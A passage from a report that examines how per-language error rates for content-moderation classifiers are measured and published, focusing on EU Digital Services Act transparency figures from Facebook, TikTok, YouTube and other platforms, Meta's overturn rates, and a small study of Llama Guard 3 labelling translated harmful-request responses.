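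Some disagreements are mistakes, though. An auditor from the capital may pass a regional insult because she has never heard it. Asking auditors to give a short reason for each verdict helps separate such mistakes from real differences of opinion. A majority vote doesn't help, because two auditors who don't know the insult will outvote the one who does.

Sending dialect messages to speakers of that dialect, as Keleg and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem, but the audit must include enough of those messages to support a conclusion. If a tenth of the traffic is in the dialect, a random audit of 300 passed messages will include about 30 dialect messages. Finding no harm in those 30 shows only that the harmful share is below about 10%, which for most classifiers is no evidence of safety. To make a claim about the dialect, a team has to sample it separately.

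## The EU's transparency reports: what published error rates by language mean

Companies that audit their own classifiers rarely publish the results. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online services handle illegal and harmful content, now requires the largest platforms to publish twice-yearly accuracy figures for their automated moderation in each official EU language. These are the most widely published error figures by language, but many don't measure what their names suggest.

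### What the law requires

Article 15 of the DSA requires online services, apart from small firms, to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by official language. At first each company chose its own indicator. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) then introduced a common template with rows for accuracy, precision and recall. Very large platforms first used it for the second half of 2025, in reports due by the end of February 2026.

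The instructions require all three figures "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this makes recall meaningless, because the system caught every violation among the posts it removed, so recall is always 100%. To measure recall properly, a company needs people to judge a sample of the posts it left up. Each company can choose its own method and describe it in a text field, and the template doesn't require a sample size or an uncertainty interval.

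### The first harmonised reports

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports from eight social media platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn covered 22, although the paper elsewhere describes LinkedIn's figures as broken down by country. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

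Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported error rates by country instead of language. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of posts. Country is a poor substitute for language, especially for small languages. Most posts from Ireland are in English, so an error rate for Ireland is almost no evidence of the error rate for posts in Irish.

These are the platforms' overall figures, in percent. The last column is not in the reports but follows from the other three.

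| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 96 | 52 | 1 or less |
| Instagram | 100 | 97 | 73 | 2 or less |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 98 | 87 | about 7 |
| Pinterest | 92 | 96 | 93 | about 74 |
| Snapchat | 84 | 94 | 95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 | about 96 |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 | about 75 |
| YouTube | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 | about 1 |
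| YouTube (ads) | 97.7 | 96.3 | 99.96 | about 59 |

If a platform calculated all three figures on the same content, they determine how much of that content broke the rules:

share violating = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall).

For TikTok, the implied share of uploads that break the rules is 0.082/0.085, or about 96%. That is far too high for ordinary uploads, so TikTok's figures must describe a selected set, perhaps posts it had already acted on. YouTube's figures imply a share of about 1%, which is more plausible for ordinary uploads. The 93.8% and the 0.15% therefore can't be compared, even though both are called recall.

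Snapchat's figures can't all come from the same content. With 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%, whatever share of the content broke the rules. Snapchat may have averaged the figures over several classifiers or countries.

Accuracy is as misleading here as it was in the first section's example. YouTube's automation caught only 0.15% of the violations, so its accuracy of 98.9% is no better than that of a program that removes nothing. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its miss rate is 48%. Ranking the platforms by accuracy alone would put Facebook first and Snapchat last.

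### How TikTok seems to calculate recall

TikTok's recall and precision in the template exactly match two other figures it has published. According to Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, TikTok's systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. The match suggests that TikTok's "recall" is the share of the violations it found that software handled alone.

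TikTok's reported recall covers only the rule-breaking posts it found, so it can differ greatly from the share of all rule-breaking posts that automation caught. Suppose a million posts break the rules and TikTok finds 600,000 of them, 93.8% through automation. The reported recall is 93.8%, but automation caught only 562,800 of the million, so its true recall is 56%.

Recall calculated this way also rises when human moderators find fewer violations, even if the software catches nothing more. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives an automated share of 94.1% for the first half of 2026, and 41% fewer human moderators for the EU than in October 2024. The small rise in the automated share is therefore not evidence that TikTok's classifiers improved.

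### Facebook's error rate in Maltese

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the last before the template, covers the first half of 2025 and explains its method more clearly. It reports an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatically removed content that Meta later restored. For Facebook posts, the rate was 18.5% in German, 10.7% in English, 6.3% in Irish and 24.7% in Maltese.

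It would be easy to conclude that Facebook's automation makes four times as many mistakes in Maltese as in Irish. But a wrongly removed post usually counts as an error only if its author complains and a reviewer agrees, although Meta also counts posts restored for other reasons. Leaving those aside, the overturn rate is roughly

overturn rate = share of removals that were wrong × share of those that authors contest × share of those complaints that succeed.

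A high error rate in Maltese could come from worse automation, more persistent users or more generous reviewers. It could also be based on very few posts, since Meta doesn't publish the number of removals beside each language's rate.

Meta's own counts show how much complaints matter. These are two kinds of violation on Facebook in the EU in the same six months.

| | Hateful conduct | Cybersecurity |
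|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 923,388 | 1,577,212 |
| Complaints about removals | 197,216 | 41,393 |
| Posts restored after a complaint | 22,804 | 38,730 |
| Restored posts as a share of removals | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Restored posts as a share of complaints | 12% | 94% |

Hateful conduct and cybersecurity removals look equally accurate if we divide restored posts by removals. But users contested 21% of hateful conduct removals and only 3% of cybersecurity removals, and 94% of the cybersecurity complaints succeeded. If the uncontested cybersecurity removals were wrong as often as the contested ones, 94% of all cybersecurity removals would be mistakes. That figure is probably far too high, since people whose posts broke the rules have less reason to complain. Still, the data are consistent with any error rate from about 2.5% upwards.

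The percentages are approximate because these counts include removals by people as well as software, and some complaints concern posts removed in an earlier period. Neither problem is big enough to explain the gap between 12% and 94%.

Even a complete record of wrong removals would not measure missed harm. The classifier in the first section removes 1,500 posts, 800 of them wrongly, and misses 300 harmful ones. If 200 users complain and the company restores 180 posts, the overturn rate is 12%. In a second language, the same classifier might also remove 1,500 posts, 800 of them wrongly, but miss 3,000 harmful ones. If the complaints form is hard to find in that language and only 40 users complain, the company might restore 36 posts. The overturn rate would then be 2.4%, a fifth of the first rate, so the classifier would appear more accurate in the second language even though it misses ten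 times as many harmful posts there.

Meta acknowledges that not all errors lead to a restored post and that not all restored posts were errors, and calls the rate a "directionally approximate" indicator. The rate may not be even that accurate for comparing languages, since users' tendency to complain could easily vary more between languages than the quality of the automation does.

Meta also reports an overall overturn rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. This is lower than the Facebook rate in any of the 24 languages, where the lowest is 5.9%, in Slovenian. The overall figure must include a lot of material that the language figures leave out. Some of it may be accounts, since Meta's software closed 105 million Facebook accounts in the EU in those six months.

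Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) measures correctness more directly and puts the share of removals that were correct worldwide at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Facebook's 96% precision in the EU template covers only automated moderation, in a different region and period, so both figures may be right.

### Complaints about posts left up

Users can also complain when a platform leaves up something they reported, and these complaints provide some evidence of missed harm. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 1.94 million such complaints about ordinary posts in the EU and then removed 190,252 posts, or about 10%.

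Independent reviewers arrived at a very different figure in another set of cases. Under the DSA, users can take disputes to a certified outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. These disputes can include potentially violating content that a platform left up, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre overturned 70% of platforms' decisions to leave up reported hate speech, and 61% of Facebook's, according to the news story *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*.

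Neither 10% nor 61% is a miss rate, because calculating one would require the total number of violating posts, including those that nobody reported. Threats in a small language may go unreported because few users outside the targeted group understand them. The two figures also cover different complaints, since Facebook's includes all kinds, even trivial ones, while only people with a strong case and some patience are likely to go to an outside body.

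### Languages outside the duty

The 24 languages exclude many that people in the EU use every day, such as Arabic and Russian. Haj Taleb argues in *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic* that Arabic is the clearest example of this gap, because some of the most serious harms and most disputed moderation errors occur in widely used non-EU languages. Turkish and Luxembourgish are also missing, although they are official languages of Cyprus and Luxembourg.

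The reports also give no error rates for Tamil, Yoruba or the other languages in most of this report's examples. A platform could fully meet the reporting duty while its classifier missed nearly everything in Tamil, as several classifiers did on RabakBench. Good results in Maltese wouldn't rule this out, since the duty covers only European languages, nearly all of which use the Latin alphabet.

Mixed-language posts are a smaller gap. The template assigns each item to the language in which the violation occurs. If only the image breaks the rules, the item counts towards no language. These rules are sensible, but the figures then depend on how well the platform identifies languages, which is hardest in short messages and dialect.

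### What AI developers publish

The duty applies to platforms, so companies that develop safety classifiers can choose which per-language results to publish. For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI published only the translated exam scores described in the first section.

HaloGuard does report miss rates by language, such as 22.2% for chatbot responses in Hindi, but the Hindi items are translations that keep the labels given to the English originals. CREST gives separate main results for only 27 of the 100 languages it claims to support.

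#### Six responses in Yoruba

Researchers outside the large companies also publish error rates, often from much smaller samples. Gaikwad sent 75 harmful requests to the chatbot Llama 3.1 in English and in machine translations into five other languages. Fifty were standard requests, and 25 came with context. A small version of Llama Guard 3, with about a billion parameters, labelled the responses. For the 25 requests with context, it labelled 24% of the Yoruba responses unsafe and none of the English ones.

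The 24% is six responses out of 25, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11.5% to 43.4%. It covers only the worse of two subsets. On the other, which has 50 standard requests, the judge labelled only one Yoruba response unsafe, so the rate for all 75 is 9%.

The interval also assumes that all 25 labels are right, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. If three of the six flags were false alarms and the judge missed nothing, the true rate in the sample would be 12%. If all six flags were right but the judge missed half of the unsafe responses, as the institutes' judge did in Japanese, the true rate would be 48%, with an interval from 30% to 67%. On UbuntuGuard, a version of Llama Guard 3 scored lower than it would have by flagging everything, so errors of either kind are quite possible.

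Gaikwad acknowledges all this and warns against relying on any single percentage. The more modest main claim is that the judge labelled 35 of 375 responses unsafe across the five languages, against none of 75 in English. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.0013). The test treats the 375 responses as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests. But the Yoruba results alone, seven of 75 against none, still give a p-value below 0.01. The difference in the judge's labels is therefore probably real. The chatbot's behaviour may differ less, though, because the judge could have raised more false alarms in other languages than in English.

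Gaikwad also compares the results with a 79% success rate for attacks on GPT-4 in 2023, and considers the lower figures consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That comparison is much weaker, because the 2023 figure came from a different chatbot and measured how often deliberate attacks succeeded.

### Whether to publish imperfect figures

One good reason to publish a biased figure is that it can still reveal a change. *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives an example from late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy concludes that wrongful removals probably rose to some extent. The appeals data could not show how many removals were wrong, but outsiders could use them to decide what to investigate.

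Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents consistency checks as a main benefit of the common format, and Trujillo and colleagues found many inconsistencies that such checks could catch. For example, LinkedIn reported taking 4 million actions on its own initiative but had submitted records of only 150,000 to the EU's public database.

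A duty to publish may also push companies to measure accuracy properly. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook asked it to publish precision and recall, and warned against using reversals on appeal as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook's first EU reports still relied on reversals. The template now requires precision and recall. Facebook's recall of 52% looks worse than its overturn rate but is more useful.

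The argument against publishing poor figures is that they can reassure people who should be worried. Davy considers the accuracy indicators published under the DSA so far essentially meaningless. A regulator that reads 93.8% as TikTok's recall may decide that missed harm is a minor problem and spend its effort elsewhere. Publishing overturn rates also gives companies an incentive to reject more complaints or make them harder to submit, since either can lower the rate.

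Platforms have reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions under the DSA. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* describes this as support for the Commission's argument that the law is not a censorship tool, but Meta's overturn rate counts each reversed removal as an error. A rise in reversals could mean that users have better protection, that platforms make more mistakes, or both.

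On balance, the case for publishing error rates by language is stronger, provided each figure is named for what it counts. "Share of automated removals later reversed" would mislead far fewer readers than "accuracy". Where a company has not measured how much harmful content its systems miss in a language, a blank with an explanation is better than a number calculated some other way.

### What to publish with an error rate

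To interpret an error rate, a reader needs to know the population it describes, the source of the labels, the sample size, the definition of an error and the date. These details follow for three of the figures above.

| | Facebook in Maltese, 24.7% | HaloGuard 2.0 in Hindi, 22.2% | Llama 3.1 in Yoruba, 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Posts that software removed | Translated chatbot responses | Responses to 25 translated requests |
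| Source of labels | Meta's later decisions | Labels of the English originals | Llama Guard 3 |
| Sample size | Not given with the rate | Part of a test with about 1,700 items per language | 25 |
| What counts as an error | A removal that Meta reversed | An unsafe response that the classifier passed | A response that the judge labelled unsafe |
| Date | January to June 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |

The three percentages are nearly the same, but only HaloGuard's is a miss rate. Facebook's figure concerns posts removed by mistake, and the Yoruba figure describes a chatbot's behaviour, not a classifier's errors.

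The date matters because both the classifier and the way a company measures it can change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that Meta is starting to use AI to help measure how common violating content is, and that its next reports will reflect this. If the measured prevalence falls, readers will need results from the old and new methods on the same posts to tell whether there is less violating content or the AI misses more of it.
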